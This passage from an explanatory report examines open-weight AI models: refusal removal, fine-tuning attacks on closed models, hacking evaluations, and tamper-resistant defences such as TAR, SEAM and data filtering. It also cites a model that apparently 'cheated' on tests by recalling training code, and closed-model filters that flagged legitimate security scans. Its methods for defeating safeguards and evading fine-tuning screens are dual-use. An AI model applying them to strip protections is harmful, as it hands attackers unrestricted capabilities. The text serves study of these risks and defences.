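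It is harder to say how many people use these models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 models without safeguards on Hugging Face and counted an average of 15,461 downloads for each. But the most popular model on its list was the ordinary base version of Mistral 7B, whose 20 million downloads made up about 11 percent of the total. Many people download a base model to build something of their own, so the average overstates the demand for stripped versions. Automatic downloads inflate it further.

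Published software gives a better idea of what people do with stripped models. Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended one. Their AI classifier labeled 411 of these, or 25 percent, as openly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as fraud, hacking or writing malware. The rest could be used harmlessly or harmfully, and general chatbots were the largest group. Here too, nobody checked the classifier's labels, and criminals are unlikely to publish their best tools.

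People have legitimate reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Security staff need to examine malicious code, as Hugging Face did after the attack on its systems, and novelists may want help with scenes that a cautious model won't write. The developer of one removal program told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into an "answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research made the technique possible, said he felt "a bit torn" about whether such models should be freely available.

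Running a large stripped model still requires expensive hardware. Vonk notes that GLM-5.3 needs data-centre machines, and concludes that the barrier to using it has dropped to "a rental bill". Users of smaller models can avoid renting hardware. Garcia and colleagues describe a company that paid a hobbyist to strip a Mistral model and offers it through an API, so customers don't need a GPU or any knowledge of how the refusals were removed. The company charges $0.20 per million input tokens for one of its unrestricted models.

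Determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but the security researcher Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker that this differs from offering the stripped model to everyone. Publishing it most helps people who would not have spent $1,200 and several days removing the safeguards.

### Do closed models have the same flaw?

Judged only by the price of removing safeguards, closed models look worse than open ones. Gomes points out that Qi and colleagues compromised the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, for less than $0.20, using ten training examples and OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Gomes concludes that restricting the release of weights doesn't fix this weakness, because any model that customers can fine-tune has it.

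Gomes is right about the training. A closed model's refusals are stored in its weights, as in any other model, and training on a few examples can change them. Anthropic's own comparison supports the point. Fasano and colleagues report that the techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. But according to Vonk, two of the three techniques can't be tried on Claude, because Anthropic's API does not permit one and the other needs the weights. The third uses only a prompt, and Claude resisted it while GLM-5.3 mostly complied. The result doesn't show whether Claude's refusals would survive if someone had the weights.

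For $0.20, however, the customer of a fine-tuning service gets only the use of an altered model, which stays on the provider's machines. The customer cannot upload it to Hugging Face, and nobody else can make a compressed copy for a laptop. If the provider closes the account, the next attacker has to start again with a new one. With an open-weight model, the first person to remove the safeguards can publish the altered version for everyone else to use.

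The provider can also intervene at several points. Before training, it can screen the examples and reject those that teach the model to help with crimes. This works against careless attackers, but Hossain and colleagues describe ways around it, such as hiding a small share of harmful examples among harmless ones or disguising them to get past the filter. Screening also cannot prevent accidental damage, because innocent examples can weaken refusals too.

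A provider that fine-tunes a model for a customer can add its own safety examples to the customer's data, or test the finished model and repair it before the customer gets access. Hossain and colleagues note that such methods depend on central control over fine-tuning, so the developer of an open-weight model cannot apply them to other people's copies.

If the altered model still complies with harmful requests, the provider can use its filters, monitor requests and ban the customer. Dombrowski and colleagues observe that, as a last resort, the provider can restrict access to a closed model or withdraw it entirely. A customer might resell access to others, as the platform in the chikungunya case did, but the provider would still receive their requests and could cut them all off at once.

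A provider that sells fine-tuning without checking the data or how the model is used offers little more protection than an open-weight release, at least until somebody complains. Even an attentive provider may take days or weeks to notice a careful customer's misuse, and the customer keeps any answers obtained before the ban. Gomes's objection is therefore a good argument for supervising fine-tuning services closely, but a much weaker argument that publishing the weights makes no difference, because people can fine-tune published weights without going through a supervised service.

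## How much harm do open-weight releases add?

Someone who commits a crime with a stripped model might have managed it with older software, a closed model or a web search instead. A release therefore usually adds less harm than people do with it, and estimating the added harm means working out what would have happened without the release. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, the added harm is well documented. For hacking, tests show that recent releases have made powerful abilities available to everyone, but there is less public evidence of what criminals have done with them.

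### Harm with and without the release

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or existing technologies. To estimate it, an analyst first describes the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. The analyst then assesses how much of this harm already happens and how well existing defences work, before looking for evidence of what the open model adds. Finally, the analyst considers how easily defenders could adapt and states the assumptions behind the estimate.

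Suppose a gang with older tools sends 20,000 fake bank emails a month. Filters stop 95 percent of them, and 1 percent of the people who receive the other 1,000 lose money, so there are ten victims. With an open-weight model, the gang sends 50,000 emails a month and the number of victims rises to 25, so the release adds 15. But if the gang could already have sent 40,000 emails with a closed model, there would have been 20 victims anyway, and the release adds only five. If email companies then improve their filters to stop 98 percent, the number of victims falls back to ten.

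Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete, though not necessarily wrong. They conclude that such studies cannot show by themselves that open models increase harm. For instance, a language model can give accurate information about dangerous viruses, but much of that information is also on the internet.

In two cases they worked through themselves, they judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws automatically, because attackers had used automatic tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexual images made without consent, even though people had long made these with Photoshop and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 with older techniques. Open image models added to the risk because users could fine-tune them to depict a specific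 person, and once somebody had shared a fine-tuned model, people with no expertise could use it.

The low estimate for software flaws relied on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions were reasonable in February 2024, but they need rechecking now that models can also turn flaws into working attacks. The estimate also covered only finding flaws, the first step of an attack.

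### Why small additions can accumulate

Every release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. If ten releases in a row each raise harm by 5 percent, each increase looks minor, but together they raise it by 63 percent.

Open-weight models' hacking skills grew in this way in the summer of 2026, although in bigger steps. GLM-5.2, released in June, scored 24 percent on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent in July, and Z.ai reported 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3 in August. GLM-5.3 scored 22 points higher than Kimi K3, but the total rise since June was 30 points. Developers' own scores can differ from outside testers' scores, but the comparison is probably fair because Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.2 was almost the same as the government testers' figure.

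The right baseline depends on who is deciding. A developer who withholds the tenth model in the example prevents only the last 5 percent, because the other nine are still available. A government considering a rule for all ten releases could prevent the whole 63 percent, so it should compare releasing all ten with releasing none. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss for dangerous abilities, it compared the model with existing open-weight models. That makes sense for a single release but would miss a gradual rise across many releases.

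The added harm also depends on who can use the models in the baseline. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5, a version of Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, only to vetted organisations. A criminal who cannot get Mythos 5 gains a great deal from an open-weight model with the same skills, even though the release does not advance what the best models can do.

Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with such baselines. They also doubt that a comparison on the day of release can determine how much harm will follow. DeepSeek-R1's better reasoning made misuse more practical for anyone who got past its refusals, and later fine-tuning could weaken its protections further. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to decide in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation.

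### What the hacking tests measured

Several organisations have tested how well recent open-weight models attack computer systems. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic counted how often GLM-5.3 produced a complete, working exploit (an attack that uses a flaw in software). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the results of joint British and American tests. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes how the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks modelled on real incidents. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's own comparison with Mythos 5, and Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* gives the most recent British figures.

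| Tester | What counted | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Complete exploits | GLM-5.3: 50 of 410 attempts | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 |
| Z.ai | ExploitBench score, with partial credit | GLM-5.3: 54.4% | Claude Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| UK AISI and CAISI | ExploitBench score, with partial credit | Kimi K3: 32% | Best US models: 76% on average |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Full control on ExploitBench | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 tasks | Best US models: 20 on average |
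| Irregular | Scenarios completed at least once | GLM-5.3: 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 in a different set |
| UK AISI | Complete attacks on a simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 3 of 10 attempts | Claude Mythos 5: 2 of 10 |

The percentages differ so much mainly because the testers counted different things. ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running code of its choice on the target. Kimi K3 never reached that last stage but still scored 32 percent. Anthropic counted only complete exploits, so its 12 percent for GLM-5.3 does not conflict with Z.ai's 54.4 percent.

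Irregular counted a scenario as complete if the model succeeded at least once, which makes an unreliable model look better. In the joint British and American tests, Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable closed models completed it in six and seven of their ten. Under Irregular's rule, all three models would count as having completed it. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models.

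CAISI found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet for cybersecurity, but about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Anthropic's result makes GLM-5.3 look almost as good as the best closed models, because a difference of six exploits in 410 attempts could easily be chance. The two findings are consistent because Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which it had announced in April, four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. By August, Anthropic and OpenAI had stronger models.

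Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison because it sells closed models, competes with Z.ai and can gain customers if people think open-weight models are dangerous. But CAISI and Irregular, which do not sell competing models, both found GLM-5.3 to be the strongest open-weight model they had tested. Supporters of openness have interests too. Nvidia, whose chief executive wants more open American models, sells the chips that run them, and employees of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face helped write the marginal-risk framework.

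Tests can overstate what a model would do in a real attack. The 32-step network had no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a way through. In a separate exercise, Irregular inserted flaws into well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code recalled from training contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that can recall the original program can detect what has changed, but this helps much less with a real flaw that was in the original too. Irregular had seen closed models use recalled code in the same way.

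The newest British tests are somewhat closer to reality because the simulated networks have basic protection such as real-time antivirus software. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 got through the hardest one. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42. The testers did not have to remove any safeguards because Kimi refused nothing, so an attacker using it would not have to spend anything on removing them either.

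Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on real browsers. Developers of open-source software publish a fix before most users receive it, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used these fixes to build working attacks for all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A user who only opened a web page could have lost files and stored passwords to an attacker. The fastest attack took 12 hours to build, and the computing cost about $1,000 per version.

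Before this, such an attack took considerable time and expertise, or special access to a leading closed model, so the experiment is unusually good evidence of what the release of GLM-5.3 added. But Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and a realistic environment for them. A criminal group might also need many failed attempts before finding a method that worked. Epoch AI spent about the same amount on Chrome, and those attacks failed.

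### What misuse have people documented?

A test shows what a model can do for someone who tries to misuse it. To document actual misuse, investigators need to find a victim or a culprit and establish which model was used.

Sexual imagery is the clearest case of added harm. By early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues could cite several incidents in which people had used open image models to make sexual pictures of others without their consent, and the number of such pictures was vast. They also warned that AI-generated images of child abuse could overwhelm the police. This harm is easier to trace to open models than other harms are, because people share the altered models openly and a model fine-tuned to depict one person has few other uses. Withdrawing the models would achieve little because they can run on a phone or laptop, but websites can remove the images and the models made specially to produce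 them.

In cybercrime, the evidence of intent is much stronger than the evidence of harm. The openly malicious applications on GitHub that used stripped models show that people want to use such models for crime, but not how many victims there have been. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects criminals to use private models to manage teams of hacking agents that break into networks and spread through them. This is plausible because criminals have already used closed models to run whole break-ins, but it is mostly a forecast.

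Nathan Lambert made the opposite forecast. More than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, he saw little public evidence that much had changed, and he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had leaked in April. He made this argument before "Black October", a series of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, and the suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance that followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it. He now expects an expensive period of repairs rather than a collapse of public infrastructure.

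Black October does not settle the disagreement. Defenders also use AI to look for flaws and report them, so a disclosed flaw may be a success for defenders. When criminals exploit a flaw, it is rarely clear from the break-in whether they found it with an open-weight model, a closed one or no model at all.

Fraud is at least as hard to attribute, because a fake bank email rarely shows which model wrote it. The best-documented frauds therefore tend to involve closed models, whose providers can read the messages. Anthropic could count the messages that Claude wrote for the fake dating-app users. If the company behind those users had run an open-weight model on its own machines, nobody outside the company could have counted the messages.

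In biology, Kapoor and colleagues cite two early studies in which language models did not give significantly better access than the internet to the information needed for an attack. They add that information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also has to do the laboratory work. But those studies tested models that are now more than two years old. CAISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. The chikungunya case shows demand for permissive models in this field, but not that anyone intended harm.

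The builder of the surveillance platform in Mali used Claude to write its software. That is the only reason Anthropic knew the platform ran local models, and the record is still partial.

A short list of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence of safety. If investigators could identify the model in one incident out of 20, there would be a 36 percent chance that they had identified none of the models used in 20 real incidents. But the lack of records is not evidence of harm either. If open-weight models had caused a sudden, very large rise in successful attacks, people would probably have noticed the rise even without knowing which models were responsible.

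### What defenders and researchers gain

People who protect computer systems can use the same models as attackers. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Of these flaws, 1,097 were of medium or high severity, and some were about 40 years old. These figures come from the model's developer, which has an interest in a high count. Epoch AI's Firefox attacks also helped defenders. The most recent attacks relied on a flaw that was not yet public. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in its 27 October release.

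Closed models can do this work too, but their filters sometimes block people who are protecting their own systems, because a request to find a flaw looks the same whoever sends it. This happened to Hugging Face when it investigated the attack on its systems, and it had to use GLM-5.2 instead. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a similar experience. The writer's team asked Claude Fable 5 to scan the team's own program for security problems, and the model's safeguards flagged the request.

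Anthropic and OpenAI try to solve this by giving vetted defenders fuller access. That helps large software companies and well-known projects most, but a volunteer who maintains a small program may not know whom to ask. The volunteer can download GLM-5.3 or use it through a host without asking anyone.

It is hard to say whether defenders gain more than attackers. Defenders have to deal with every flaw, while an attacker needs only one that works. But defenders know their own systems and can search their programs for flaws before releasing them, and one repair can protect millions of users. Kapoor and colleagues expected this better access to favour defenders. The Firefox experiment shows a limit to that advantage, because the attacker could use the repair to work out where to look. Ament and colleagues make no claim about the overall balance.

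Outside researchers also need the weights for much of their work. Arditi and colleagues could find and suppress the refusal direction in 13 models only because they could read and change the models' internal activity. TamperBench needed the weights of every model it attacked. Researchers who study toxic speech may need a model to produce it, and a closed service would block that output. Researchers can also repeat an experiment years later if they have downloaded the model, whereas closed developers regularly retire old models.

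The same research can help attackers, since it led to refusal ablation. But if the weights had stayed private, refusals would have been just as fragile, and outsiders would have had less evidence of it. Some scientific questions can't be answered with the weights alone. To find out whether a model's bias comes from its training data, for instance, a researcher also needs the data.

Open models also have a political benefit. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for them, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). A closed developer decides on its own what its model will say about an election or a religion, and which countries may use it. Those decisions matter a great deal if millions of people get their information through a few such models. With the weights,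 a university or government can change the model's behaviour and keep using it even if the developer objects.

Variety among models can also make society less fragile. When thousands of products depend on one model, a fault in that model affects them all, whereas customised versions are less likely to fail in the same way. But many customised versions are built from the same few models, such as Qwen, and may share their faults. Open weights also do little to reduce concentration in the chip market, and few organisations can afford to train a leading model from scratch.

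Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the marginal-risk framework gives no way to weigh these benefits against the harm, and that it cannot cover unforeseen dangers. A release that adds some fraud could still be worthwhile, and one that adds very little harm could still be a net loss if it brings even less benefit.

### Who can run the largest models?

The strongest open-weight models need expensive machines, which limits who can misuse them. 4o4-ai's *Claude Mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering* summarises Lambert's argument that people who fear open weights forget both this and the additional software that turns a model into an effective hacking tool. He is right about someone with only a laptop, but his argument applies less to organised criminals, who can rent what they need.

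GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up 320 gigabytes, which fits easily on a server with eight H200 chips. At $2 per GPU per hour, the server costs $384 a day. Kimi K3's weights are too large for one of these servers, so a user needs two, at about $770 a day. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the newer model as built on the same base, so it probably needs about the same hardware. A government or a profitable criminal group can easily pay this, but the cost is a barrier for a teenager or an amateur fraudster.

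Smaller models lower the barrier further. The blogger jyn estimates in *we have a year to fix security everywhere* (2026) that a machine able to run GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller and faster model from Z.ai, costs between $5,000 and $15,000. A smaller model is probably worse at hacking, but a group that owns the machine can use it to attempt attacks day and night for little more than the price of electricity.

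People who use a model through a host's API don't need their own hardware, and the host may not stop harmful requests. Epoch AI told GLM-5.3 that the Firefox attacks were a security exercise but otherwise behaved like a real attacker. No provider, including Z.ai, refused or intervened.

### How the gap gives defenders time

The best open-weight models trail closed ones by some months, so defenders can see which abilities will soon be available to everyone. AISI describes this gap as advance notice of when an ability will appear without the protections that closed developers can apply.

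Anthropic tried to use this time when it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. It gave only trusted defenders access to the model, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than five months later, which ended most of their head start. If attackers had been able to download a comparable model in April, they could have started looking for the same flaws when the defenders did.

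After defenders find a flaw, the developer must fix it and customers must install the update. If the fix takes one month and installation takes another four, the head start runs out before the last customer is safe, even if the defenders found the flaw on the first day. Ament and colleagues therefore recommend shortening the time between publishing a repair and delivering it, or keeping the repair private until it is ready to ship. Firefox and Chrome already deliver updates every week, but the attacks on Firefox took less than two days.

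Tom Uren, writing in Lawfare, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to focus on securing their own systems and those of companies. This makes sense for flaws that someone can repair. But some old medical and industrial equipment never receives updates, so its owners would have to disconnect it or protect it in some other way. A few months' notice also does little for someone whose classmates can already make sexual images of them with a model on a laptop.

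## Can safeguards be made to survive fine-tuning?

Defenders would need less of a head start if a model's safeguards stayed in place after release. Ordinary refusal training does not survive fine-tuning, so researchers have tried to build more durable safeguards into the weights. One approach is to train the finished model so that later fine-tuning cannot easily change how it behaves on dangerous subjects. Another is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that removing the refusals gives an attacker little dangerous information. Filtering the data has held up much better in tests, but an attacker with suitable texts and a modest budget can still train the missing knowledge back in.

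Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard in a downloadable model, so a defence can only make removal harder. There is a limit to how much harder, because an attacker with the resources to train a comparable model from scratch would not need the released one.

A defence must also leave the model useful. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) notes that a developer could get strong resistance by overwriting the weights with noise, but the model would then be useless. Any claim about a defence should therefore report both how much dangerous ability an attacker recovers and how much ordinary ability the model loses.

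### Rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa and colleagues developed Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method that starts from a model that already has a safeguard. The training program makes a copy of the weights, fine-tunes the copy on harmful material for 64 steps, as an attacker might, and measures how dangerous the copy has become. It then adjusts the original weights so that the next attack achieves less. In the main experiments, it ran this cycle 750 times.

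In plain notation, TAR looks for the weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

a × average of harm(attack(θ)) + b × damage(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the copy after a simulated attack, and the average is over several kinds of attack. The harm term is large if the attacked copy is still dangerous. The damage term is large if the model has become worse at predicting ordinary text, or if its internal activity on that text has drifted from the starting model's. The numbers a and b set the balance between the two terms, and for biology the team used 4 and 1. Ordinary safety training would use harm(θ) instead of harm(attack(θ)), because it reduces harm only in the model the developer releases, not in the one an attacker will make from it.

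How well the defence worked depended heavily on how the team measured harm. When the team tried to raise the attacker's training loss, the model learned to make the loss jump during the first few steps of an attack, but it soon fell again. The defence worked better when the team rewarded uncertainty, so that the attacked copy spread its probability over many possible next words whenever the text was about the dangerous subject.

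The team tested TAR on a Llama 3 chat model with eight billion weights. The table compares it with RMU, a widely used "unlearning" method, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. RMU trains the model so that its internal activity on dangerous text moves towards a random direction, while its activity on other text stays the same. The figures are the percentages of correct answers to multiple-choice questions on subjects related to weapons and hacking. Guessing would score 25 percent.

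| Subject | No defence | RMU before attacks | RMU after attacks | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2 | 64.9 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 | 46.0 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Hacking | 46.4 | 29.5 | 42.2 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

Before the attacks, RMU looked almost as good as TAR. The attacks restored most of the knowledge in the RMU models but very little in the TAR models, even though they typically ran for 500 steps, nearly eight times as long as the simulated attacks.

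However, TAR lowered scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, with the biology version falling from 67.3 to 54.7 percent. A developer that competes on benchmark scores would probably not accept that loss. TAR was also much less effective at preserving refusals than at restricting knowledge. After fine-tuning attacks, 63.9 percent of attempts to get harmful answers from the TAR model succeeded, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary chat model.

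Other methods try to make harmful fine-tuning ineffective without simulating it during training. RepNoise trains a model so that its internal activity on harmful text looks like random noise, which should give an attacker's fine-tuning less to build on. In Tamirisa and colleagues' tests, 74.5 percent of attempts succeeded against it after fine-tuning. They tested it on an older Llama model, so the comparison with TAR is rough.

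SEAM makes a model "self-destructing", meaning that it loses its general ability when somebody fine-tunes it for harm. According to *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026), SEAM trains the model so that the wecheck changes that make harmful answers more likely point away from those that make ordinary answers more likely. If the two directions were exactly opposite and equally steep, a small step that lowered the loss on harmful answers by 0.1 would raise the loss on ordinary answers by about 0.1. After many such steps, an attacker would have a model that would comply with harmful requests but could no longer do much.

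### What happened when other people attacked the defences

These methods have mostly done worse when tested by people who did not invent them. Casper and colleagues observe that research on defences often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other teams attacked the same kinds of defence, the defences lasted several hundred training steps at best, even those designed to withstand tampering. Defences that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

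*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left TAR out of its comparison because the method was delicate and expensive to run, and because two other teams had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent.

Unlearning has a similar record. Tse and colleagues conclude that it tends to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it, and that a very small amount of further training can restore that knowledge, even if the training examples are unrelated to it.

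Attackers can defeat some defences without any training. Kuo and colleagues did this to models protected by TAR and SEAM, generally raising the share of harmful requests that succeeded from under 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the same weakness in three more models, including one with a self-destructing safeguard and one whose developers had built safety into its original training. SEAM's safeguard is triggered only when somebody fine-tunes the model, so the knowledge it protects stays in the model and can be reached in other ways.

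Kuo and colleagues also trained models to withstand one of their own attacks. This usefully lowered the success rates by 10 to 20 percent, but many of the attacks still worked.

### Why a defence can look stronger than it is

A developer has to stop every attack, and an average can hide the one that works. TAR's 35.2 percent in biology is an average over 26 attacks. It would have been almost the same if 22 of them had achieved nothing and the other four had restored all the knowledge, and anyone who found one of those four would have undone the safeguard completely. Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR was weaker against some kinds of fine-tuning that differed from those used in its training.

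They also showed that they could patch such weaknesses once they knew about them. That would help with a closed model, but a patch to an open-weight model would come too late for the copies already downloaded. Testing every attack before release is not practical, because even plain fine-tuning has many settings, and the choice of training examples alone can decide whether an attack succeeds. Casper and colleagues add that researchers have rarely tested tamper-resistant methods against other changes to a model, such as merging it with another one.

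Some researchers measure the fine-tuning a defence withstands in training steps and others in tokens, computing time or money, which makes it hard to rank defences from different papers. Even step counts may not be comparable, because a step may use eight examples or 64. A defence that lasts 500 steps might have withstood 4,000 examples or 32,000.

The questions used to measure dangerous knowledge can also give misleading results. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the biology test that most of these studies use. A model that learned to do this during an attack would seem to have recovered a good deal of virology knowledge. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868 questions. In a separate version of the test, they scored each possible answer on its own so the model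 could not compare them.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Defences added after training have to deal with knowledge the model already has. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, tried to prevent the model from acquiring it. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, and varied how much biology they removed from the training data.

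The filter has two stages. First, a program searches every document for terms connected with dangerous biology, such as "pathogen". Documents with fewer than two of these terms, which make up more than 90 percent of the total, go straight into the training data. A small AI model then reads the rest and estimates whether each one is really about a dangerous subject. This second stage is meant to keep harmless documents, such as a news report that mentions two pathogens.

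Because the compute-intensive stage handles so few documents, the whole process took less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model. It ran for about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, which would cost roughly $5,800 at $2 per GPU hour. A developer with a much larger data set would pay more.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and threw out every document with two or more listed terms. This removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main part of training, many of them harmless. The model did no better than chance on biology questions when the answer choices were hidden. On multiple-choice questions it scored lower than the unfiltered model, as intended, but not as low as models with the best defences added after training. The team saw no loss in reading comprehension, common sense or general knowledge outside biology.

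Filtering's main advantage was its resistance to attack. The team attacked the models by fine-tuning them on scientific papers about the dangerous subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted for more than ten times as long as models with defences added after training. Those defences included circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activity when it processes harmful text.

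The team also fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, as a company might do with its own documents. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models showed no more knowledge of dangerous biology than before. A business that adapts a filtered model is therefore unlikely to restore this knowledge by accident, though it can accidentally remove a model's refusals.

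O'Brien and Casper also co-wrote the review that recommends filtering for open-weight models, so the two publications are not independent. But Rathi and Radford reached a similar result in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that both teams found that undoing a filter took orders of magnitude more compute than undoing a defence added after training.

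### What it costs to put the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues themselves write that ten thousand steps "is not a very large amount". Anyone who can run 100 steps already has the hardware, software and skill to run thousands more. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such attack would cost about $50 in GPU time, partly because the model is small. The 305 million tokens are also only about 0.06 percent of the model's original training data.

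Data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. The attack used 24,453 papers that other researchers had collected to study this problem. Creating that collection, along with related data sets and the test questions, cost more than $200,000. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to gather good material, and that truly dangerous material would be harder to find than the fairly harmless papers they used. They do not know how good the material would have to be.

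This obstacle would mostly hinder the first attacker, since others could download the retrained model, just as they now download versions with refusals removed. Filtering still changes who could be first, because restoring the missing knowledge takes some understanding of the subject, which removing refusals does not. A lone amateur without that understanding would probably get stuck, but a well-funded group with a trained biologist might not.

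### What filtering cannot prevent

A model can use information in its prompt even if that information was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions based on summaries of scientific papers. The filtered models did badly on them without the relevant summary in the prompt, but well with it. An agent that can search the web could find such texts itself.

Circuit breaking did better here because it disrupts how the model processes the subject, wherever the information comes from. Models trained with it often failed to give the right answer even when the answer was in the text they were given. Filtering and circuit breaking address different weaknesses, so a model with both withstood more kinds of attack than a model with only one. But none of the models withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

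How much this matters depends on what the user could do without the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it themselves. A beginner, however, may not know which of 500 papers is relevant or how to apply it. Human experts search for information in their field better than beginners do, and Casper and colleagues suspect the same is true of language models. If so, a filtered model with web access would be less helpful than an unfiltered one, but they know of no direct test of this in large models.

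Filtering also works only for certain kinds of harm. Some researchers removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data, and their models were sometimes easier to talk into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because toxicity and willingness to help with a crime are tendencies, which a model can display without precise knowledge. By contrast, a model can learn facts about a virus only from a small set of documents. A model may even need examples of bad behaviour to recognise and refuse it.

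Whole scientific fields seem easier to filter out of training data than small topics. Bengio and colleagues conclude this in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, contrasting broad domains of knowledge with narrower behaviours, and Casper and colleagues report that filtering for niche topics has failed. One likely reason is that most of a small topic's background also appears in related texts, which stay in the data.

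Hacking is even harder to filter out, because it is largely a general skill. A filter could remove descriptions of known attacks, but a model that reads and writes programs well already has much of what it needs to find flaws in them. To prevent that, a developer would have to remove so much programming text that the model would be useless to most paying customers. Casper and colleagues list the overlap between attack and defence in cybersecurity as an unsolved problem for filtering.

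Two recent open-weight models illustrate the difficulty. Moonshot reduced the hacking data used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model still matched Claude Mythos 5 in the British tests. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how well it would have done without the reduction. GLM-5.3's gains over its predecessor at writing exploits came entirely from fine-tuning, which a filter on the original training data would not have affected.

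Filtering is more promising for biology. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, the developer of the open-weight Inkling models, argues that much biological knowledge consists of specific findings, such as which reagent works under which conditions, and that a model has to read these because it cannot easily work them out by reasoning. The company concedes that a sufficiently capable model might still infer some of what the filter removed. If so, filtering would become less effective as models improved at reasoning, regardless of how well it does in tests on today's small models.

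Legitimate users lose the filtered knowledge too. A vaccine laboratory, for example, may want a model that knows the virology a developer has removed. It could restore that knowledge by fine-tuning the model on its own papers or including them in the prompt. These workarounds help attackers, but they also make filtering less of a burden for honest specialists.

### Can developers go further than filtering?

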